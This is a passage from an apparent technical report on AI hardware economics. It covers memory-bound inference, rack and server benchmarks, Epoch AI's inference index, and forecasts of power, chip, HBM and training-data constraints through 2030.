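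The chips also read each user's stored context, the intermediate results that a model keeps for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For a user with about 8,500 tokens, reading it adds 0.5 microseconds per step, while the arithmetic for that user's next token takes 0.3 microseconds.

| Users at once | Memory time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
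|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 ms | 0.0003 ms | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 ms | 0.03 ms | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 ms | 0.3 ms | 730 | 730,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 ms | 3 ms | 170 | 1.7 million |

With one user, the arithmetic circuits are busy 0.03% of the time. The next 99 users add almost no memory traffic, but with 10,000 users, reading their contexts accounts for most of it. Reading each context takes longer than doing its arithmetic, so arithmetic never becomes the bottleneck for generation, however large the batch.

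The first row overstates the demand on memory, because Kimi K2.6 is a sparse model and uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for comparison, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, according to NVIDIA. A large batch of tokens uses nearly all the weights, so the error shrinks toward zero as the number of users grows.

Reading a prompt, unlike generating text, requires very little memory traffic because the model processes all the tokens together. An 8,000-token prompt takes about a millisecond of arithmetic per user, and operators process new prompts while the memory is busy with generation. In Epoch AI's model, this overlap makes arithmetic the bottleneck at about 870 users per rack, or at 130 if prompts are 25,000 tokens long. Operators also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks all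 the guesses in one pass. This triples the speed of generation at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Each step also took an extra 5 milliseconds. The model does not treat links between chips separately, so the 30% figure also reflects time spent on them. These corrections lower the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

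Coding agents shift the bottleneck back towards memory. They resend the same long history at every turn, and the system reuses stored results for most of it, which leaves little prompt arithmetic to do. SemiAnalysis notes that these histories fill the HBM, so operators have to move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and fetch them back quickly.

### Memory size, bandwidth and links

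The H200 makes a useful natural experiment because NVIDIA kept the H100's processor and changed the memory. Each chip has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35. A simple rule shows what each change is worth. If every user must receive a token within a time t, the number of users a system can serve is

users = (bandwidth × t − size of weights) / size of one user's context

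unless the memory fills up first, in which case the limit is (memory size − size of weights) / size of one context.

The next table applies this rule to Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights and 25,000-token contexts, each of which takes about 0.8 gigabytes. The second row is an imaginary chip with the H200's memory size and the H100's bandwidth. The last four columns give the number of users per chip at different speeds.

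| System | Memory | Bandwidth | 35 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s | 70 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 H100s with larger memory | 1.1 TB | 27 TB/s | 42 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | 38 TB/s | 93 | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 Blackwell Ultras | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | 208 | 122 | 65 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell Ultras | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 277 | 191 | 134 | 75 |

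At 35 tokens per second, the H200 serves about four times as many users as the H100 with the same processor. Its larger memory nearly doubles the number of users, and its extra bandwidth more than doubles it again. This is close to the best case, because the model's weights nearly fill an H100 server's memory. With a small model that leaves plenty of memory free, the gain shrinks towards 1.4 times, the ratio of the bandwidths.

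Fast links let more chips share one copy of a model's weights. If 72 chips are split into nine servers of eight, they need nine copies, and each chip reads 62 gigabytes of weights per step. If they are linked in a single rack, they need one copy, and each chip reads 7 gigabytes. This only works with links as fast as NVLink. The rack can serve a third more users than the nine servers when each user gets 35 tokens per second, twice as many at 70, and fourteen times as many at 120, because at that speed an eight-chip server spends almost the whole step reading weights.

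Lower precision also helps partly by saving memory. If the H200 server stored the weights at 8 bits instead of 4, they would fill a terabyte, and the server could handle only 15 users per chip instead of 93 at 35 tokens per second. With the same change, the rack would serve about 3% fewer users. Blackwell chips can also do arithmetic at 4 bits, which Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) cannot, but this helps mainly with long new prompts.

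The rule leaves out arithmetic, latency and the gap between rated and real bandwidth. It also leaves out speculative decoding, which roughly makes up for that gap. The exact speeds in the table therefore matter less than the pattern. A comparison between two machines can give almost any ratio, depending on how close the required speed is to the older machine's limit.

### Racks against servers in benchmarks

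Tests of total output show almost no benefit from larger groups of chips. MLPerf is an industry benchmark, and NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a results page in Chinese, lists scores for the same chips in racks and in eight-chip servers (B200 and B300 are the server versions). Dividing each score by the number of chips gives tokens per second per chip:

| Model | B200 server | GB200 rack | B300 server | GB300 rack |
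|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,320 | 6,750 | 8,790 | 8,660 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 11,630 | 12,220 | 13,940 | 14,530 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 215 | 246 | 271 |

The racks range from 8% worse to 10% better. All three models fit easily in one server, so spreading the weights over more chips saves little.

The table also separates the effect of memory size from that of bandwidth. GB200 and GB300 racks have the same memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has 288 gigabytes per chip instead of 186 and does 4-bit arithmetic faster. The GB300 produces 19 to 28% more tokens in these tests. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* reports an 11% gain when each user gets 64 tokens per second, and finds that the GB200 is still 12% cheaper per token.

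Tests with agents give very different results. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* replays recorded coding sessions on a newer model with 2.8 trillion weights. At 107 tokens per second per user, GB300 racks process 169 times as many tokens per chip as H200s. The ratio falls to 112 at 212 tokens per second and 43 at 318.

These ratios need some care because the count evidently includes text that the agents read, most of it from stored context. At 107 tokens per second each, 48 users would receive only about 5,100 tokens per second in total, less than half the site's figure for a single chip. The H200's figure is also 70 tokens per second per chip at all three speeds, with about one request at a time, so it probably comes from a single configuration.

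The larger problem is that Kimi K3 does not fit in the memory of eight H200s. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, and the eight chips hold only 1.1 terabytes, so part of the model has to go in a second server or in slower memory. In its summary of the same benchmark, NVIDIA claims up to 80 times the H200's output per megawatt on Kimi K3, but only up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 1.6 trillion weights do fit. These are a vendor's best cases, but one would expect a larger gain on Kimi K3 because of the memory limit.

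Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counts how many coding agents a system can support while meeting targets for speed and for the delay before the first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 rack supported 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio was 24. NVIDIA says the model was DeepSeek V4 Pro. Memory alone can't easily explain a gap that large for a model that fits in memory. The speed targets, the links and 4-bit arithmetic probably all contribute, and less careful software tuning for the older chip may too.

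### Epoch AI's index

Buyers and forecasters need a single number for how well a chip runs models, and FLOP/s is a poor one. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. His Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a 2026 article from the Russian technology site iXBT, is the fullest press account of the index. According to the article, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in storage and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, link speed and support for low precision. The index expresses scores in GB300 equivalents, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput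 Is the Fix* (2026) notes. A context of that length would take more than 8 gigabytes per agent on a model like Kimi K2.6, so the workload favours chips with a lot of fast memory.

One GB300 counts for about eight H200s on this index, although its peak speed at 8 bits is only 2.5 times as high. The simple rule above gives a ratio of 3 at 35 tokens per second, 4.6 at 50 and 18 at 70, so eight is a reasonable figure for moderately fast service. That figure would be too high for bulk work with small models and too low for a model too large to fit on an H200 server.

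The index describes what hardware could do with good software, and it doesn't adjust for the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI compared it with measurements on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the modelled throughput. Comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but a check of one chip on one model can't show whether they do. SemiAnalysis' results on the same model suggest that the H200 falls further short, in which case the index understates the GB300's advantage over the H200 on that model.

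### Was this a jump?

A company that replaced every H200 with a GB300 got an eightfold gain per chip in little more than a year, much faster than hardware usually improves. The H200 became the main Hopper chip on sale only in late 2024, and NVIDIA had shipped about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025.

The world's stock of chips improved much less. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1, as reported by iXBT), while peak 8-bit computation grew 2.6-fold. By the end of that period, Blackwell chips made up half of the stock's peak computation and 73% of its capacity to run agents. They therefore provided 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak computation as the rest of the stock, much of which was older and held the average down.

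How far above trend this puts the year depends on the trend one picks:

| Trend for comparison | Growth per year | Extra progress from a 4.6-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit computation in the same year | 2.6× | 7 months |
| Inference capacity, Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 3.4× | 3 months |
| Total memory bandwidth of AI chips | 4.1× | 1 month |

The gain looks largest in the first row partly because plain computation grew slowly that year. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. The last row is the fairest comparison for work limited by memory, and it shows almost nothing unusual.

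Epoch AI estimates that the H200, whose only real improvement over the H100 was its memory, rose from about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Yet the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at 70 million TB/s, still fits a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a trend that already includes gains like this one.

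The 4.6-fold figure could also be too high. Growth over the year could have been as low as 2.9-fold, barely above the growth in peak computation, if Blackwell chips generally run at half their modelled rate, as the GB300 did on Kimi K3, and all other chips reach theirs. The agent benchmarks make this unlikely, but they cover few models, mostly the newest.

Growth will probably slow from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as chips sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. The next chip, Rubin, is also a smaller improvement. Epoch AI's index rates its VR200 version at about 2.2 GB300s. The VR200 has NVLink connections twice as fast as the GB300's and somewhat more than twice the memory bandwidth, so a job limited by memory and links should gain by roughly the same factor.

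Growth in demand can use up gains of this size quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for prompts of 128,000 tokens. Demand at current prices was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, and the available proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the extra capacity from better memory and links over the year to mid-2026 would cover three months of growth in demand. The proxies are rough, since nobody outside the companies knows how large the models processing those tokens are, and smaller models can meet much of the demand at lower cost.

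### Faster answers for one user

A larger stock of chips can run more agents, but it can't run any one of them faster. The time a chain of reasoning takes is its number of tokens divided by the number generated per second for a single user.

Operators can generate tokens faster for each user by serving fewer users at once, but total output falls sharply. In MLPerf results that Nexithon Technologies cites from November 2026, a Rubin rack serving 1,536 requests produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With only five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, about five times as many, but the total fell to 804, about a sixtieth of what it had been. On GB300 racks running Kimi K2 models, SemiAnalysis measured 10,203 tokens per second per chip when each user received 63 per second, and 731 when each user received 143. The cost of a million tokens rose from 6 cents to 88 cents.

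A 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes 52 minutes at 32 tokens per second and ten minutes at 161. Agents gain less because they also wait for their tools. If the same job includes 20 minutes of running tests, the total falls from 72 minutes to 30, a speedup of 2.4 times instead of 5. Faster attempts also ease the limit on reinforcement learning updates described earlier.

More memory bandwidth alone won't raise single-user speed much further. With a handful of users on the GB200 rack, reading all of Kimi K2.6's weights at the measured 30% of peak bandwidth takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delay adds 5 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the step by less than a fifth. Halving the delay would shorten it by almost a third, and by more if the few users need only some of the experts. The delay comes from communication between chips, uneven loads on the experts and the time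 software takes to start each operation, so better links and better software would both help reduce it.

The largest gains claimed for new hardware tend to be at high speeds per user. NVIDIA says that Rubin produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user. This is much more than the factor of 2.2 per chip because the GB300 is probably near its limit at that speed and can serve few users. The H200 in the earlier table similarly drops from 93 users per chip to 8 when the required speed doubles. Rubin's 30-fold gain would be real for someone who needs answers that fast, but at 35 tokens per second the gain should be much closer to twofold.

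## Could power, chips or memory run short, or become plentiful, suddenly?

A better chip is useful only once factories have made it in quantity and there is enough electricity to run it. Epoch AI's 2024 report on growth to 2030, which gave the second estimate of the latency wall, also forecast whether supplies would let AI training keep growing at its usual pace until then. More than two years later, parts of that forecast can now be checked.

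For each constraint, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share of it that one developer could devote to a single training run, and the number of FLOP that share could support in two to nine months. It combined the uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation and took the tightest constraint as the limit. It linked some of the inputs because heavy spending on chips will probably coincide with heavy spending on power.

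| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit on larger runs and chips the second. The other two constraints were training data, which had the widest range of estimates, and the latency wall, which would only limit still larger runs.

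The forecast matches the past trend. The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth gives 2 × 10^29. The forecast is therefore best read as a claim that no shortage will break the trend before 2030.

In mid-2025, Grok 4's training compute was about three times what this path predicts for that date. The path reaches 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, and nobody has publicly confirmed a run that large, though developers disclose little. A lack of hardware doesn't explain this. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that site could do 10^27 FLOP in six weeks.

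### Six gigawatts for one run

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to 1,700 watts, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become 28% more efficient each year, making them four times as efficient by 2030. It expected the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and longer runs, of about seven months instead of 72 days, to cut it to a third.

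27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

That is over seven times the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. The factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic looks safe, since Meta has already trained a large model that way. The power needed also depends heavily on the length of the run, and a developer who wanted to finish in three months would need about 14 GW. The gain in chip efficiency is the least certain of the three.

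| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | Power for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8× | 13 GW |
| 28% (Epoch AI's assumption) | 4× | 6 GW |
| 40% (Epoch AI's later figure for leading chips) | 7.5× | 3 GW |

The early evidence favours the upper half of this table. New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power for its 700,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.6 kW each, barely less than the 1.7 kW of 2024. If efficiency had improved by 28% a year, the figure would be about 1 kW by now. New Carlisle may not have the most efficient chips on the market, but even Blackwell Ultra does only 1.26 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100. Training at 4 bits could make up the difference if it proves accurate enough.

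Later estimates fall inside the same range. In a joint study, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect a leading training run to need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI projection of 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer that year. The higher figure extends a trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the power needs of leading machines had doubled every year.

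Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centres at 40 GW in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW, slightly more than it needed.

This estimate is fragile because the 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers. With 10% growth instead of 15%, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and one run could get 3 GW. With 20% growth, 59 GW would be left for AI, and one run could get 15 GW. The joint study with EPRI is closer to the 20% case. It estimated that US capacity for AI was around 5 GW and could exceed 50 GW by 2030, which by the same rule would give one developer about 13 GW.

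### Power in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the power available to the computers at each site. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40% to that. About four in five of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Power for computers, November 2026 | When complete | Completion |
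|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

A single campus has therefore reached 1 GW, the low end of the 2024 forecast's range, about four years early, but the high end of 5 GW is still far off. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list will have 2.3 GW by then. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a fast builder could still start a bigger one in time.

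Construction of frontier data centers is running a little late. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling, by July 2026. By November, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW, and Abilene was close to it or just above. The other two, Microsoft's Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus, ranked below Abilene and had probably not reached 1 GW. A delay of some months is ordinary for projects of this size and far less serious than a national power shortage.

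The worst delays are in the grid. In 2024, new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a connection, new transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two. Developers have responded by putting data centres next to power stations or generating their own power. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, though two utilities tried to limit it to 300 MW, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Colossus 2 runs partly on seven 35 MW gas turbines, with batteries to smooth the peaks. Those turbines could supply about a quarter of its computers' maximum power draw. The same article says that xAI ordered another power plant from abroad because the US market was short of capacity, so generating power on site can also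 involve delays.

Money is much less of an obstacle. At 2024 prices, a kilowatt of data-centre power ran about $17,000 worth of H100s, and a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. Epoch AI calculated that paying for power plants and fuel as well as chips would raise a developer's spending by only about 20%. The increase would reach 40% by 2030, because a dollar's worth of chips draws more power each year. AI companies can therefore outbid most other buyers of electricity and turbines.

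National power supply has grown fast enough before. The US added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, and a gas or solar plant can be built in under two years. Epoch AI thought that supplying more than about 100 GW for AI would take an unprecedented effort. If US capacity for AI passes 50 GW in 2030, one more doubling would bring it to 100 GW. Power seems likely to delay individual sites for the rest of this decade, and to limit the whole industry only near the end of the decade or later.

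### Enough chips for one run

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that factories would make 30 to 100% more AI chips each year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. New computing capacity would then grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. By Epoch AI's count, it has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips. Quarterly figures vary widely. For example, Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

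The size of the largest possible run also depends on how much of the world's stock one developer can use. Epoch AI's central estimate was 26%. It assumes, as in the power calculation, that one developer gets a third of the supply and uses 80% of that for training. This estimate looks high today. In a later essay, Epoch AI notes that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the industry's. The table shows how fast the world's stock would have to grow from 15.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to supply one run at the end of 2029.

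| H100 equivalents for the run | One developer's share | World stock needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (enough for 2 × 10^29 FLOP) | 26% | 77 million | 1.5× |
| 20 million | 10% | 200 million | 1.9× |
| 100 million (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 26% | 385 million | 2.2× |
| 100 million | 10% | 1 billion | 2.8× |

The stock of chips tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Even if growth slowed to twofold a year, there would be enough chips for the run that Epoch AI called feasible. Reaching Epoch AI's central estimate with only a 10% share would require faster growth than the current rate.

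### From packaging to memory

An AI chip needs three scarce things: logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory (HBM); and advanced packaging, which joins the dies to the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the dies and does the packaging, which it calls CoWoS, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

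Packaging was the tightest of these in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, about 37,500 a year later and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) Capacity therefore grew by about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025, well above the 60% a year TSMC had announced. The four designers' share of packaging then fell to between 80 and 85%.

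Memory became the main shortage during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how it happened. China had been a large buyer of HBM, and Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls closed the market. The controls freed a lot of memory for American buyers, but they were moving to chips that need much more of it, such as NVIDIA's B300, which has about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, American buyers were using nearly all the world's HBM.

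Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of these designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The latter figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the component cost estimates are all wrong in the direction that moves it most. The designers' spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Prices rose again in 2026. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a $190 billion investment budget to more expensive components, and that Meta raised its own budget by $10 billion, citing the same cause.

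If Microsoft's case is typical, companies are paying about 15% more for the same equipment, so a fixed budget buys 13% less. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, that is a delay of about two months. The loss is noticeable but modest, and these budgets are growing fast enough to cover it.

All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them. The supply of advanced logic chips will probably tighten next, because Rubin and other new chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers also want.

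The 2024 forecast correctly identified packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks in chip production. It also ranked power as a tighter constraint than chips, which has not held so far. In 2026, memory is the clearest limit on how much computing capacity the industry as a whole can add. But the ranking was for 2030, and power could still become the tighter constraint by then, since some grid delays are longer than any in chip making.

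### Quick shortages and slow relief

Demand for AI chips can multiply within months, as it did in 2023, while supply depends on projects that take years. The next table combines figures from Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and its later work.

| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Buy tens of thousands of GPUs | Half a year |
| Build a data centre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | 1 to 2 years |
| Take a site from first construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
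| Build a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Re-equip an existing chip factory | 2 years, including 12 to 18 months' wait for machines |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |
| Build a transmission line | 10 years |

Packaging has been quicker to expand, though it too needs complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff. TSMC opened a new packaging plant in 2023 and more than doubled its capacity the following year.

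New supply also takes time to turn into working computers. A logic die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before shipping. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof of a data centre building and switching on its computers.

Shortages can ease faster when producers divert capacity from other customers. Much of the increase in HBM between 2023 and 2024 came from factories that had been making ordinary memory. AI chip designers can also outbid phone makers for logic wafers. Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, so one buyer can dominate a process if it pays enough. Diverting capacity helps less as the AI industry's share approaches 100%, which is why memory and packaging are harder to expand than logic.

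There are also few suppliers. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic, and three companies make nearly all the HBM. At 2.5-fold annual growth, half of all AI computing power is less than about nine months old. If an accident, a war or a trade ban stopped deliveries for a year, existing chips would keep running, but the world would end the year with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A sudden shortage could set AI back by a year. A sudden surplus of one component could not easily speed it up by as much, because the supply of the other components would still limit production.

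### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

In a separate essay, Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of computing power even if nothing goes wrong. According to the essay, investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion at once because they are unsure what AI will earn. They instead fund a smaller one, perhaps tenfold, and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next.

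Each round of expansion takes longer than the last. A company can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once and buy $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $10 billion to $30 billion expansion needs a giant data centre and perhaps a power plant, which take two or three years to build. A $300 billion expansion would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time.

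In 2025 OpenAI had access to over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks longer lead times would delay this until around 2035. Most of the delay comes from assuming that investors wait for the results of each round before funding the next. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two factors of ten, so if companies ordered everything earlier, the longer lead time would delay them by less than two years. The delay reaches five years only if the waits accumulate.

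So far, companies have ordered the next generation of sites before learning how much the current one can earn. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and they invested $156.1 billion. It projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle may find it harder to keep up their investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their combined investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth depends on borrowing and reserves, and lenders can lose confidence in much less time than it takes to build a power plant. However, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

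Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect 24 months. It then doubled the number of GPUs in another 92 days. Some of the usual time is therefore avoidable, at least for a site of about 300 MW, but this is weak evidence about chip factories. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies could apply for permits before they have funding, that governments could push projects through, and that robots might one day speed up construction. It also accepts that the true effect could be as small as four months for each tenfold increase.

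The argument is right about direction, and it makes a sudden expansion of hardware less likely. Its date of 2035 is much less well supported, because it depends on companies avoiding a risk that they have chosen to take. The essay predicted that training runs would keep growing fivefold for another year or two as developers gave them a larger share of their chips, so a slowdown might show first in the chips left for experiments.

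### If one shortage ended overnight

Logic chips, memory, packaging and electricity each limit how much computing power the world can add, and the lowest limit sets the total, as in the roofline model. Removing that limit helps only until the next lowest one is reached.

If ample power suddenly reached every data centre, the immediate gain would come from chips that companies had bought but could not switch on. If those were all the chips sold in the past six months, an extreme assumption, the world's working capacity would rise by a factor of 1.6. That equals six months of progress at 2.5-fold annual growth, because switching on the backlog only restores growth that the power shortage had delayed. After that, capacity could grow no faster than chip deliveries.

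Making electricity free as well would add little. Power plants and fuel add about 20% to the cost of the chips, so a given budget could buy up to 1.2 times as many chips. With memory sold out, much of the savings would only push up the price of the chips available.

If HBM became plentiful, packaging would still limit chip production. AI chip designers already use 80 to 85% of CoWoS packaging capacity, so taking the rest would let them make at most 1.25 times as many chips. After a year at that rate, the world would have about 15% more computing power than otherwise, equivalent to less than two months of extra growth. The first additional chips would take at least eight weeks to ship. Designers could instead put more memory on each chip, which, as with the H200, would help more with running large models than with training them.

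A large gain would require memory and packaging to become plentiful together. Logic would then be the limit, but AI chips use only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that if TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to GPUs until 2030, the largest feasible training run would be about ten times bigger. That would leave no new chips for phones and PCs, so tripling AI's share is more realistic. If AI chip output tripled for a year, the world would end that year with 2.2 times the computing power it would otherwise have had, putting it about ten months ahead.

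Those chips would also need data centres and power. At 2.5-fold growth, the world adds about 24 million H100 equivalents in 2026. If all of them were as efficient as Blackwell Ultra, which draws 1,400 watts and does the 8-bit work of 2.5 H100s, they would draw about 13 GW, not counting servers and cooling. Three times as many would draw 40 GW. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list will have a combined 9 GW when finished in 2027 and 2028. Most of the extra chips would sit in warehouses until someone built the data centres and power plants to run them.

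## Could a shortage of training data leave extra computation unused?

A sudden gain in hardware could leave developers without enough data to make full use of it. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text, and people write new text much more slowly than factories add computing power.

### Why computation needs data

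Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP, and the Chinchilla rule sets D = 20N. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, so

D = √(20C/6) ≈ 1.8√C

Ten times the computation therefore calls for √10, or about 3.2, times the data and a model 3.2 times as large. If all 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training had been pretraining, the rule would call for 41 trillion tokens. A run ten times as large would call for 130 trillion.

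A developer who can't find more data can still make the model larger. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula behind the Chinchilla rule, which gives a model's loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss from the part of language that nobody could predict. The second term is the loss added by too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little data. A larger model reduces only the second term, so its benefits eventually run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculate that with data limited to 300 trillion tokens, larger models could add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but this would take two to three orders of magnitude more computation. Progress would slow for three to six years and then level off.

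### Counting the world's text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text from the size of Google's index. They searched for 100 words whose frequency on web pages they knew, and worked out the number of pages from the number of results. They then multiplied this by the length of an average page:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

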